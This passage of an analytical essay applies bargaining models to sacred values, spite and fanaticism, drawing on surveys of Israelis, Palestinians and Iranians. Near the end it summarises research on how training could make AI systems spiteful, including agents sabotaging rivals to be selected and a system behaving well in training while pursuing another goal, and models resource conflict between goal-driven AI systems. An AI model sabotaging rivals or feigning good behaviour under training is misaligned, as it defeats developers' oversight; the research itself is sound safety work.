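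The model may exaggerate how single-minded people are. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, asked 1,200 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about several values. The right of refugees to return to their former homes in Israel was sacred to 78 per cent of them, and protecting the family to 91 per cent. In the control group, people ranked social values such as the family above political ones such as the right of return. If lives are sacred as well as land, each side also has a sacred reason to avoid the deaths a war would cause. If each side considers the expected deaths as bad as a drop of three percentage points in its chance of getting the shrine, the zone runs from 0.57 to 0.63.

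### Offering money and offering recognition

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people in a real conflict react when offered a material benefit for giving up a sacred value. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed participants as absolutists if they ruled out a compromise no matter how great the benefit to their people. By this definition, 46 per cent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54 per cent of the students about Jerusalem and the right of return, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees about the right of return.

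Each group took part in two experiments about hypothetical two-state peace deals. In each experiment, a randomly chosen third of the participants read a basic deal in which their own side gave up something sacred. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest read the basic deal with an added concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values. The researchers designed this concession to have no material worth.

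| Group | What its own side gives up | Added material benefit | Added concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognizes the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
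| Settlers | 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognizes the legitimacy of the right of return, without taking in refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
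| Refugees | Recognizes the Jewish people's right to Israel, with refugees settling only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return |

The researchers measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. They also asked refugees whether they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. As an economist would expect, the material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among students and settlers who were not absolutists. But it increased both among absolutists in all three groups.

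The absolutists reacted as if the offer of payment were a further wrong, which lexical priority alone does not predict. Someone who ranks land above money should be indifferent to the payment or mildly pleased by it, since it makes a bad deal no worse. A side payment could settle the quarrel over the throne, but here it would move the parties further from agreement. Two of the added benefits were simply peace and prosperity. The gains from not fighting create the zone of agreement in the first place, yet a reminder of them hardened the absolutists' opposition.

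The same aversion appeared in a survey unrelated to peace deals. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) describe in *Psychology out of the Laboratory* how they asked Palestinians in 2005 whether it was acceptable for a martyr's family to request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Most thought it unacceptable, and the larger the sum, the less acceptable they found it.

Concessions by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half (a factor of 0.518), as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at a suicide attack (0.519). Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters. But the evidence is less consistent on violence than on anger. Average support for violence fell clearly among refugees but only marginally among settlers, and Ginges and colleagues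 report no such fall among students.

The concession didn't make people noticeably more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully, which suggests they didn't take it as a sign that the other side would keep its word. More likely, the concession turned a taboo trade-off into something closer to a tragic one, in which both sides gave up sacred values.

In the shrine model, such a concession could give the two sides a range of acceptable draws instead of a single one. Suppose A values an apology from B as much as an extra ten percentage points of chance at the shrine, while B minds making it as much as losing four. A will now accept a draw that gives it at least a 0.5 chance, and B will accept one that gives A up to 0.56. This works only if the side receiving the apology values it more than the other side minds making it.

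That condition is demanding. Israeli recognition of the right of return calmed the refugees, but it was also the basic deal that the settlers opposed. The reverse was true of Palestinian recognition of a Jewish right to the land. Encouragingly, something close to a mutual exchange of recognition reduced hostility in both groups. But the experiments measured anger and support for violence, and people can hate a deal less and still consider it worse than fighting.

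Public figures on both sides wanted recognition from the other side first. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, told an interviewer in June 2006 that if Israel apologized for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod argue that negotiators miss an opportunity when they leave such matters until last or try to bypass them with material incentives.

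### Nuclear power, patience and ways out

People can treat even a recent dispute as sacred. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear program while the United States drastically reduced military aid to Israel. Participants who held the program sacred predicted more anger among their compatriots when the deal also included $40 billion for Iran, but other participants did not. Only eight participants held the program sacred, and they were divided between the two versions of the deal, which is far too few to support a firm conclusion.

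In a much larger later study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,418 Iranians online and asked them about nuclear energy, then asked another 579 about nuclear weapons. Under the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programs. One variant added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened further United Nations sanctions if Iran refused.

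About 14 per cent of the first group said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. Money and sanctions had similar effects on these people, so the researchers analysed the two together. Either one lowered respondents' approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. This suggests that sanctions can backfire just as payments do. However, the fall in approval was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction.

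In the weapons study, offers of money did not backfire, although a similar share of people, 13 per cent, gave the same absolute answer. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely with sovereignty, nationalism and religion, and note that many of the country's religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But only 75 people in this second study held the weapons program sacred, and the difference between the two studies was not statistically significant, so it may have been too small to detect an effect. At the least, an absolute refusal on a questionnaire does not reliably predict that an offer of money will backfire.

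Sheikh and colleagues list further replications in Indonesia, in disputes over Islamic law, and in India, in disputes over Kashmir and the Babri mosque at Ayodhya. The same circle of researchers carried out these studies and the ones in Iran, so they are not independent checks. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review from this research program, still warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire, but grants that cost-benefit calculation may also play a large part in conflicts.

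Sacred values may also prolong a conflict by making victory seem closer. In a second survey, of 555 Palestinian adolescents, Sheikh and colleagues asked how distant the Nakba felt, meaning the exodus of Palestinians when Israel was founded in 1948. Those who held the right of return sacred placed the Nakba 0.73 points closer on a ten-point scale, though they were no worse at estimating how many years had passed. They were also less likely to say that Palestinians would never return (17 per cent against 26 per cent). Among respondents who did expect a return, those who held the right sacred thought it would take about 16 years, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that fell just short of significance. People usually give less weight to a reward the longer they must wait for it, so a party that feels a distant victory is near has less reason to accept a modest settlement now.

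The adolescents also imagined an Israeli invasion during which they could leave on pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Three-quarters of those who held all three core issues of the conflict sacred refused to leave, compared with 61 per cent of the others. When the alternative was training abroad to serve their country later, 65 per cent of the first group and 56 per cent of the others refused. The gaps are modest, and most of the others also refused in both cases.

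Sacred values also seemed to resist social pressure. In the larger survey, people who did not consider Palestinian control of borders and airspace sacred ranked it higher after a reminder that other Palestinians supported it or that Israelis opposed it. Those who did consider it sacred barely changed their ranking. A change in public opinion is therefore less likely to persuade the most committed people to accept a settlement.

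### How firm the refusals are

People can tell an interviewer that land is priceless without having to give anything up for it. Tetlock and colleagues themselves warned that people may say they give a value infinite weight but act otherwise when they have to choose. In *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) went further, arguing that most of the research had involved low stakes and that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. For example, a health service that calls life priceless still has to decide which treatments to fund.

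In one experiment, Baron and Leshner asked people to think of a benefit great enough to justify an act they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. The share of challenged values that people called absolute fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share for unchallenged values did not change. Many absolute values therefore gave way to reflection, but most did not. The exceptions people found were most often trades in kind, such as sacrificing some species to save more, rather than trades for money. When two protected values conflicted, people thought in two-thirds of cases that it would not be immoral to sacrifice at least one of them.

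Changing how a trade is described can also make it more acceptable. According to Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, Tetlock's studies found that people are more willing to accept the sale of organs when told that it is the only way to prevent deaths. The sale still involves money, but the choice now appears to be between two sacred values.

Small risks seem to be exempt from the taboo. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) cites Baron and Leshner's finding that people objected less to a genetically engineered wheat when its chance of doing harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. True lexical priority would not allow this exception. If both sides in the shrine dispute disregarded differences of less than one percentage point, they would accept any draw that gave A a chance between 0.59 and 0.61. That range is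 narrow, but they would no longer have to agree exactly on the odds.

Tenbrunsel and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether people abandon sacred values under pressure. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs, one for a logging company and one for a Native American tribe that held the forest sacred. Half wrote beforehand about the principles at stake, as passionately as they could. If talks failed, the case would go to court. When both sides thought they had a 75 per cent chance of winning, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, against 4 per cent of the others. When both thought they had only a 25 per cent chance, none of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, against 8 per cent of the others, but this difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that such issues are sometimes "pseudo-sacred", meaning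 that people stand on principle when they have a good alternative to a deal.

But a sincere defender of the forest would behave in much the same way. With a 25 per cent chance of losing in court, the tribe would lose one of its four groves on average, and with a 75 per cent chance it would lose three. Someone who cared only about the trees should reject a deal that gives up two groves in the first case and accept it in the second. Tenbrunsel and colleagues similarly say that a weak alternative to a deal may threaten the sacred value more than a concession would. The students were also instructed to trade, whatever they wrote in their essays. Their scoring sheets deducted 800 points for each grove the tribe lost and added 400 for each school the company paid for, so two schools made up for one grove.

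The backfire effect is hard to explain as a bargaining posture. Someone who calls land priceless to raise its price should welcome a higher bid, or at least the bid shouldn't make them more willing to support violence. The absolutists in the surveys also weren't negotiating. But their answers had no consequences for them, so the surveys can't show how many would still refuse if refusing meant losing their homes or their children.

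Governments facing real losses have sometimes compromised on sacred values and sometimes refused. Israel removed its settlers from Gaza in 2005 despite religious claims to the land. Dehghani and colleagues mention in their first study that Israel at first rejected material aid that Germany offered as reparation, although it was in dire financial straits. In 2006 the Hamas-led government refused to say that it recognized Israel's right to exist. Ben Israel pointed out that it endured an international boycott as a result, left its own employees unpaid and put its leaders at risk of assassination, and that a few words might have eased all of this. He took this as proof that the refusal was one of the movement's core values. Hamas had narrowly won an election that January with the help of religious voters who strongly opposed the peace process, so its leaders may also have feared losing them.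 In that case the refusal was partly a tactic, which worked only because those voters sincerely rejected recognition.

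## Values that count compromise or the rival's gain as a loss

A party can reject terms that are otherwise good for it because it regards agreeing as wrong in itself, or because the terms also benefit its rival and it counts the rival's gain as its own loss. In 2006, the Hamas-led government refused to say that it recognized Israel. Saying so would have transferred no land or money, so any loss to Hamas would have come from saying the words.

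### What signing costs

Suppose two sides can divide a prize, with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2 as before, but each counts any agreement, whatever its terms, as a moral loss. The loss is k_A for A and k_B for B, measured as fractions of the prize. Fighting brings no such loss. Each side adds its moral loss to the smallest share it would otherwise accept, so A accepts any share x of at least p(1 − d) + k_A, and B accepts any x up to p(1 − d) + d − k_B.

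The distance between these limits is d − k_A − k_B. A bargain therefore exists only if the two moral costs together are no more than d, the fraction that fighting would destroy. (If they equal d, a single division leaves both sides indifferent.)

If agreeing lowers A's payoff by 0.05 and B's by 0.10, the range of shares for A that both sides would accept shrinks from 0.48–0.68 to 0.53–0.58. If it lowers each payoff by 0.12, they fight, because A demands at least 0.60 and B will concede no more than 0.56. One side's aversion to compromise can be enough to prevent a deal. If agreeing lowers only B's payoff, by 0.25, B demands 0.57 of the prize and A still demands 0.48, which together exceed the whole.

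Two sides that dislike drawing lots face the same condition, but they may be able to settle another way. Here every agreement brings the loss, so changing the terms doesn't avoid it. A payment between them doesn't help either if money is worth the same to both, because it only moves value from one to the other.

A more destructive war can make a settlement possible. Two sides that each count agreeing as a loss of 0.12 will settle if fighting would destroy more than 0.24 of the prize. Moral objections to fighting have the same effect. If B also counts the killing as a moral loss of 0.06, it expects only 0.26 from a fight and will concede up to 0.62, which is enough for A. But if the two sides' moral losses from agreeing add up to more than 1, then under any division at least one side would rather lose the whole prize than sign.

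### Rotten compromises

People both admire and despise compromise. Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, traces this to two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, one good can always replace another, so compromise is always possible and a bad compromise is only a mistake. In the religious picture, some things are not negotiable, and giving way on them is a sin or a betrayal. Politics in secular states draws on both pictures. For example, France's constitution declares the country indivisible, which is one of the attributes of God, before declaring it secular.

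Margalit calls any deal within the zone of agreement an anemic compromise, and his example is Abraham's purchase of a burial place from Ephron in Genesis. In what he calls a sanguine compromise, both sides make real concessions, which typically also express recognition of the other's point of view. Many people refuse to give that recognition. A party that thinks its opponent has no legitimate claim can still buy a field from him, but it can't make real concessions without seeming to admit that his claim is legitimate.

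Margalit adds that each side in a bitter dispute also compares a deal with having everything, which it believes it could win with enough sacrifice, so partition looks like surrender. Suppose each side feels a loss of b times the share of the prize it gives up. If A gives up 0.4, B gives up 0.6. These shares always add up to 1, so the combined moral loss is b however the parties divide the prize, and no division works if b is greater than d.

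Margalit argues that some agreements are wrong to sign even on good terms. A rotten compromise establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating people as if they were not human. The victims are usually not a party to it. He considers the Munich agreement of 1938, which transferred the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia to Germany, rotten for a different reason. Hitler signed it, and Nazism denied the shared humanity on which morality depends. If Walther Rathenau, a statesman of the Weimar Republic, had made the same demand in the name of the Sudeten Germans' right to self-determination, one might have rejected his argument, but it would have been a moral argument. In the model, x would be the same in both cases, but k would be much larger with Hitler.

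The loss from compromising also varies with the rival. According to Commonweal, Margalit suggests in a later book that a compromise with Stalin was more acceptable than one with Hitler, because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not exclude any human beings from morality altogether.

Margalit first defines a rotten compromise as one to avoid "come what may", then admits that this is an overstatement. He thinks people should accept one if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. His test case is the United States Constitution, which protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over escaped slaves. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the compact between North and South "a covenant with death". James Madison defended the import clause as a bargainer would, by comparing it with the disagreement outcome, since imports could have continued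 forever under the old arrangement. Margalit is stricter, holding that nobody may accept systematic cruelty that lasts beyond a generation for the sake of people born later, unless this is the only way to prevent something much worse. He thinks the twenty-year clause pushed this test to its limit.

So on Margalit's account, no amount of land or money can make up for a rotten compromise, but preventing greater cruelty can. This exception could apply quite often, since wars cause a great deal of cruelty. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (Hall, 2022) distinguishes rotten compromises from dirty ones, which politicians ought to make even though they do wrong by making them. For a dirty compromise, the gains from peace can exceed k.

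In *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise*, Gillot-Assayag objects that humiliation is partly subjective. Some white Southerners felt humiliated when desegregation took away their privileges. This is a serious problem for a theory of which compromises people ought to refuse, but it matters less for predicting which ones they will refuse, because an unjustified sense of humiliation narrows the zone of agreement as much as a justified one.

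### Principles, interests and values with no common measure

In *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, Räikkä (2025) disputes philosophers' common assumption that conflicts of principle are harder to compromise on than conflicts of interest. He grants that the two differ, since someone who opposes euthanasia on principle must think its supporters are mistaken, whereas someone selling a flat can simply want a certain price. He examines three reasons why principles might be harder to give way on: people don't see a false view as a legitimate claim, they regret such concessions more, and they fear for their integrity and reputation.

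Räikkä finds the same obstacles in conflicts of interest. A seller who loves her old house may find a lower price unthinkable, and a businessman may want to be known for never giving way. People do compromise on principles, usually to serve a goal important enough to justify it. In the model, k can be small in a dispute over principle and large in a dispute over money. Räikkä leaves open which kind of dispute is harder to settle in practice and doubts that much research exists on the question. The negotiation experiment with business students suggests that the difficulty depends partly on how each side expects to fare without a deal.

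The model also assumes that each side can put a number on its moral loss. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, argues that nobody can do this for some pairs of values. He compares a policy that distributes welfare fairly with one that produces more welfare but distributes it less fairly. Suppose neither seems better. If they were even roughly equal, a significant increase in the welfare produced by the less fair policy would make it the better one. But the choice may remain just as hard, in which case the two were not roughly equal. Boot concludes that people can still compromise between such values, but reason does not determine which compromise to make, and the gain in one value never makes up for the loss in the other.

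If he is right, k is sometimes a range. Suppose each side knows only that its loss from agreeing would be worth between 0.05 and 0.15 of the prize, so the two losses total between 0.10 and 0.30. A bargain exists if war would destroy 0.4 of the prize, and none exists if it would destroy 0.05. If war would destroy 0.2, no fact about their values settles whether a bargain exists, and reasonable people on the same side will disagree about whether to sign.

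### The fanatic

Martin Luther called the Anabaptists fanatics, and philosophers have argued ever since about what the word means. Voltaire stressed cruelty, while Locke stressed a certainty that no argument could change. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, finds broad agreement that fanatics have an unwavering commitment, are rigidly certain about it, and are willing to sacrifice their own and other people's interests to preserve or realize it.

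On Katsafanas's account, a fanatic holds at least one sacred value. People who hold such a value refuse to trade it or even consider trading it, and Katsafanas adds that no argument could dislodge their commitment. For them, opening talks may violate the value even before anyone makes an offer.

Katsafanas thinks that many people hold sacred values without being fanatics. Fanatics are also fragile, in that they need the value to know who they are, identify with a group devoted to it, and feel that it is in danger whenever others don't accept it. Needing the value for their identity could explain why they would rather lose a war than sign away the same land, since they may stop being believers if they sign but not if they are defeated. In the model, k applies to an agreement and not to a defeat. The sense of danger also makes coexistence harder, because unbelievers kept out by a border still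 don't accept the value.

None of this depends on whether the cause is good. John Brown killed five supporters of slavery in 1856, and in 1859 he raided the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising. Katsafanas considers him a fanatic with a just cause, whereas the philosopher Quassim Cassam reserves the word "fanatic" for people with perverted ideals. Katsafanas's usage suits the study of bargaining better, since a refusal to compromise has the same effect on the zone of agreement in either case.

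### Whether a truce is a bargain

Absolutist movements nevertheless make agreements. Hamas refused to recognize Israel but proposed a *hudna*, or truce. In *Another Look at "Israel's Hamas Portfolio"*, Brown (2009) thought the proposal deserved dispassionate study. The two sides later reached a truce. The National Interest's *Truces versus Permanent Peace* (2013) reports that the truce was holding in January 2013 and that a leading cleric in Gaza had issued an edict making it a sin to violate it. Many Israelis saw the truce as a lull in which Hamas could rearm, and the two sides were at war again in 2014. According to Powell, Nazi Germany signed its August 1939 pact with the Soviet Union mainly to isolate Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

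Kant, whom Margalit quotes, held that a treaty which secretly reserves grounds for a future war is only a truce. By that standard neither agreement was a peace. But a truce is still a bargain if both sides prefer it to fighting on. If it covers a fraction t of the period they care about, and they then fight with the same odds, it saves td instead of d. Signing it may also be a much smaller moral loss than making peace, because neither side has to give up a claim or recognize the other. If d is 0.2 and each side counts peace as a moral loss of 0.12, no settlement is acceptable to both. If each counts a truce as a loss of only 0.02, both can gain from one that lasts more than a fifth of the period, and they can renew it when it runs out.

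A truce works only if neither side expects the other to gain strength in the meantime, and the skeptical Israelis feared that their opponents would. It also fails when the present situation is intolerable, as it was for Garrison, who saw every year of truce with the slaveholders as another year of slavery.

The chapter *Truce!* argues that people wrongly dismiss truces as mere stepping stones to a permanent peace. *Jus Interruptus Bellum* (2017), a critical notice of the philosopher Nir Eisikovits's book on the theory of truces, finds plausible his claim that there are conditions between war and peace. Breen (2017) agrees that truces deserve attention but argues that the ethics of making them must draw on the principles of just war theory. If truces count as agreements, the zone of agreement is empty far less often than the rhetoric of absolutist movements suggests.

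### Britain and Germany, 1939–40

The approach of war in 1939 shows how learning about an opponent can rule out a bargain. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was prepared to believe this might be a first step towards expansion in the east, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. That doubt faded after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, and Britain's willingness to make concessions faded with it.

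A moral cost that depends on the partner would produce this pattern. Suppose Britain would feel no cost in dealing with an ordinary German nationalist but a cost of 0.3 in dealing with a man like Hitler, and Germany would feel none in either case. If Britain believes it faces the second kind of leader with probability r, its expected cost is 0.3r. With d at 0.2, a bargain exists only if r is at most two-thirds.

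Germany was also uncertain about Britain. Hitler ordered the attack on Poland on 25 August 1939 but canceled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the actual invasion, he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell therefore accepts that poor information may explain when the war began, but he doubts that it explains why the two countries fought at all. Hitler sought terms after Poland fell and again after France fell in June 1940, and Britain refused both times. He ordered preparations for a landing in July and an air offensive on 1 August. Powell argues that by then Germany was attacking because Britain was standing firm, and no longer because it misjudged whether Britain would.

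Britain's reasons for refusing are harder to establish. Margalit thinks that any effort to come to terms with Nazi Germany was rotten, but Chamberlain had signed at Munich in good faith as a genuine compromise. Britain may also have refused because Hitler had broken his promise to make no further demands, which gave it little reason to trust him. Or it may have feared that a free hand in the east would make Germany stronger in any later dispute, just as taking the Sudetenland had stripped Czechoslovakia of its defenses. Powell treats concessions of this kind as a commitment problem. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether Britain would have accepted Hitler's terms with an unbreakable guarantee of its own safety, which nobody could have offered. The case does show that the fanatical side may be the one that wants a deal, since any moral loss from agreeing would have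 fallen on Britain.

### Subtracting the rival's share

Spite is a terminal preference for frustrating what another agent wants. A spiteful party values an agreement less the more its rival receives, whereas a moral objection to agreeing is equally strong whatever the rival receives. A simple way to model spite is to set each side's utility to its own share minus some multiple of the other's.

Let A's multiple be s_A and B's be s_B. A division that gives A a share x is worth x − s_A(1 − x) to A. A fight leaves A with p(1 − d) on average and B with (1 − p)(1 − d), so it is worth p(1 − d) − s_A(1 − p)(1 − d) to A. Setting these equal and solving for x gives the least that A will accept:

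p(1 − d) + d × s_A / (1 + s_A)

By the same steps, B wants at least (1 − p)(1 − d) + d × s_B / (1 + s_B) for itself. Subtracting both demands from the whole prize gives the width of the zone:

d(1 − s_A × s_B) / [(1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)]

If both sides have the same weight s, the width simplifies to d(1 − s)/(1 + s). In general, it is positive only if the product of the two weights is below 1.

The formula can be read as a dispute over how to divide d, the amount that peace would save. Each unit that goes to B hurts A by s_A, so A wants at least s_A units for itself. If s_A is 2, A demands at least two-thirds of the savings. B will accept the remaining third only if the weight it puts on A's gains is at most one half.

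| A's weight | B's weight | Product | Shares for A that both accept (p = 0.6, d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.547 to 0.613 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 to 0.585 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 exactly, and nobody gains |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | None |

A more destructive war could outweigh the moral loss from agreeing, but it can't make a bargain possible when the product of the two sides' spite weights is 1 or more. A larger d only widens a bargaining zone that already exists, which requires a product below 1. If both weights are 1, for example, each side regards the other's ruin as full compensation for its own.

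### Opposed goals, supremacy and hateful projects

When the product of the two weights is exactly 1, A's ranking of outcomes is the reverse of B's, so no change of outcome can please both. This is Schelling's pure conflict, and it arises with weights of 2 and 0.5 as well as with 1 and 1. The quarrel over the flooding was milder because both sides regretted the damage to the valley.

When both sides' weights on the rival's gain are above 1, they could agree to destroy part of the prize even though they can't agree on how to share it. If both weights are 2 and each side loses 0.1 of the prize, each is 0.1 worse off from its own loss and 0.2 better off from the other's, for a net gain of 0.1.

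War may also destroy things the parties value apart from the prize. If A cares about its soldiers and B takes no pleasure in their deaths, avoiding those deaths is a gain from peace, even when the two want opposite outcomes for the prize.

A party can have a weight of 1 without malice. A state that wants to be stronger than its rival values its own share minus the rival's, which is the same formula. If two states each want supremacy and nothing else from the prize, no division exists that both prefer to fighting. If each also cares about the absolute size of its share, the weights fall below 1 and there is again a narrow range of acceptable bargains. A bargain also exists if only one of them wants supremacy, as in the fourth row of the table, though that side takes most of the savings.

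One side may also want to create something that the other abhors. Suppose A would use its share to breed animals for fighting. B minds each unit A spends this way four times as much as it values a unit of its own, while A doesn't care what B does. The product of these two weights is zero, and both sides accept any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.52. B tolerates the breeding because war would leave A with 0.48 on average anyway. But if B also regards consent as complicity, and this moral objection weighs more than 0.2 to B, no division is acceptable to both.

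If each side abhors the other's project this much, both would be better off if neither went ahead, so they could agree to ban both projects. The worst case is an opponent that has no use for the prize and wants only to stop A. The two sides' goals are then strictly opposed, and they have a reason to settle only if conflict would bring losses outside the prize.

### How training could make AI systems spiteful

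The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, covers a general wish to harm others, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong. According to the paper, spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds the destruction less, since the rival suffers too, and gets more out of winning. This matches the model, where the zone is only about 0.01 wide when both weights are 0.9, so a small misjudgment is enough to miss it. Vengefulness may be especially dangerous once fighting starts, since each attack gives the other side a new wrong to avenge. The weights could then pass 1 during a war that began when a bargain was still available.

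Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, and the researchers worry that certain measures favor spite. The clearest case is selection on relative performance. Suppose an agent can score 8 while its rival scores 9, or can sabotage the rival so that the scores are 6 and 5. Sabotage helps the agent get selected if the developers keep whichever agent comes first, but hurts its chances if they select on absolute scores. An agent that succeeds through many rounds of sabotage may come to want the rival's failure for its own sake.

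Spite can also benefit an agent because others give way to it. In the table, a weight of 3 raises the least that A will accept from 0.48 to 0.63, and an opponent that knows this will concede more. Training could therefore favor a spiteful agent even though the agent never adopts spite as a tactic. Systems that learn by imitating people could also learn spite from examples of pointless retaliation. A system may also learn a sensible habit of punishing cheats and apply it too broadly. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of agents that all cooperate under the threat of permanent punishment. Because nobody cheats, nobody carries out the threat, and training doesn't correct its harshness.

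Evidence from humans offers some support for the last of these ideas. The researchers find that people rarely want to harm others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is universal. Deterrence is a likely reason this wish evolved, yet people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

To address these causes, developers could select agents on absolute performance, replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, reward agents for benefiting others, and filter out spiteful examples. The researchers think such measures are moderately more likely to help than to harm. A less spiteful system might get worse deals from its rivals, but the researchers expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful the system is. A useful system must also sometimes punish others to deter them, and outsiders may struggle to tell this from spite.

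The researchers mainly doubt whether the remedies would work when most needed, in a system whose goals developers have otherwise failed to control. If motives learned early in training persist, developers would have to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and what final goal they lead to. If early motives don't matter, the remedies work only if the system adopts the goal that training rewards, rather than merely behaving well in training while pursuing another. The researchers say they are not confident of success in either case, but some of the measures may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

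## Goals that can use every unit of resource

Two parties can have incompatible goals without any ill will. Suppose one AI system aims to make as many paperclips as possible and another as many staples. Neither cares whether the other succeeds, but both need steel and neither will ever have enough. Every ton that one gets is a ton the other can't use, so they may seem bound to fight.

But an agent that wants all of a resource may still accept part of it. Both goals here are linear, so 500 tons of steel are worth half as much as 1,000. Suppose there are 1,000 tons, each system has an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy 100 tons. Each expects 450 tons from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives the paperclip maker between 450 and 550 tons. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.1, the zone of agreement runs from 0.45 to 0.55, so its width is d, as it was for the disputed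 territory.

An agent would refuse every division of 1,000 tons of a resource only if 999 tons were worth no more to it than none. Such an agent would be extremely risk-seeking, and even risk-seeking agents prefer a lottery for the resource to a fight over it.

With linear goals, whatever one system gains in the division, the other loses, and their only shared interest is in not losing the 100 tons. This interest grows with the amount at stake. If a war over a galaxy of 100 billion stars would ruin a tenth of them, settling would save ten billion stars for the two sides to divide.

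### A goal that one per cent can satisfy

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, observes that what people want for themselves usually loses value quickly as they get more of it, while what they want for others loses value more slowly. But someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies for the sake of owning them.

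If an agent with a satiable goal replaces the paperclip maker, the zone runs from 0.005 to 0.55. This agent is fully content with 1 per cent of the steel, has no use for more, and is half content with half of 1 per cent. If it fights, it is equally likely to win far more than it needs or to get nothing. Fighting is therefore worth half of full contentment to it, the same as a sure share of 0.005. The staple maker will still let the other side have up to 0.55.

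| A's goal | B's goal | Fraction destroyed (d) | Shares for A that both accept (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0.5 exactly, and nobody gains |
| Content with 1 per cent | Linear | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.55 |
| Content with 1 per cent | Linear | 0 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
| Content with 1 per cent | Content with 1 per cent | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.995 |

The gains are also much larger. If the satiable agent takes 1 per cent of the steel, it is certain to get all it wants instead of having an even chance, and the staple maker gets 990 tons instead of an expected 450. Two linear agents who split it evenly gain only 50 tons each.

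A bargain with a satiable agent exists even if fighting destroys nothing, because the agent could still lose the little it needs in a fight. Military strength also has less effect on what it demands. A linear agent whose chance of winning rises to 0.9 demands at least 0.81 of the steel, but a satiable agent with the same chance demands only 0.009, and no increase in strength could raise that above 0.01.

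This easy bargain could fail for two reasons. The satiable agent may want more steel as a means, for example to defend its 1 per cent against a neighbor that holds 99 times as much and can always use more. It may also have a weak linear preference for steel beyond that 1 per cent. This preference barely changes what the agent demands while its first 1 per cent is at risk. But if the enemy already can't take that 1 per cent, only the weak preference is at stake in a fight over the remainder, and the agent will bargain over it as a linear agent would, demanding at least 45 per cent.

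### Dividing the galaxies

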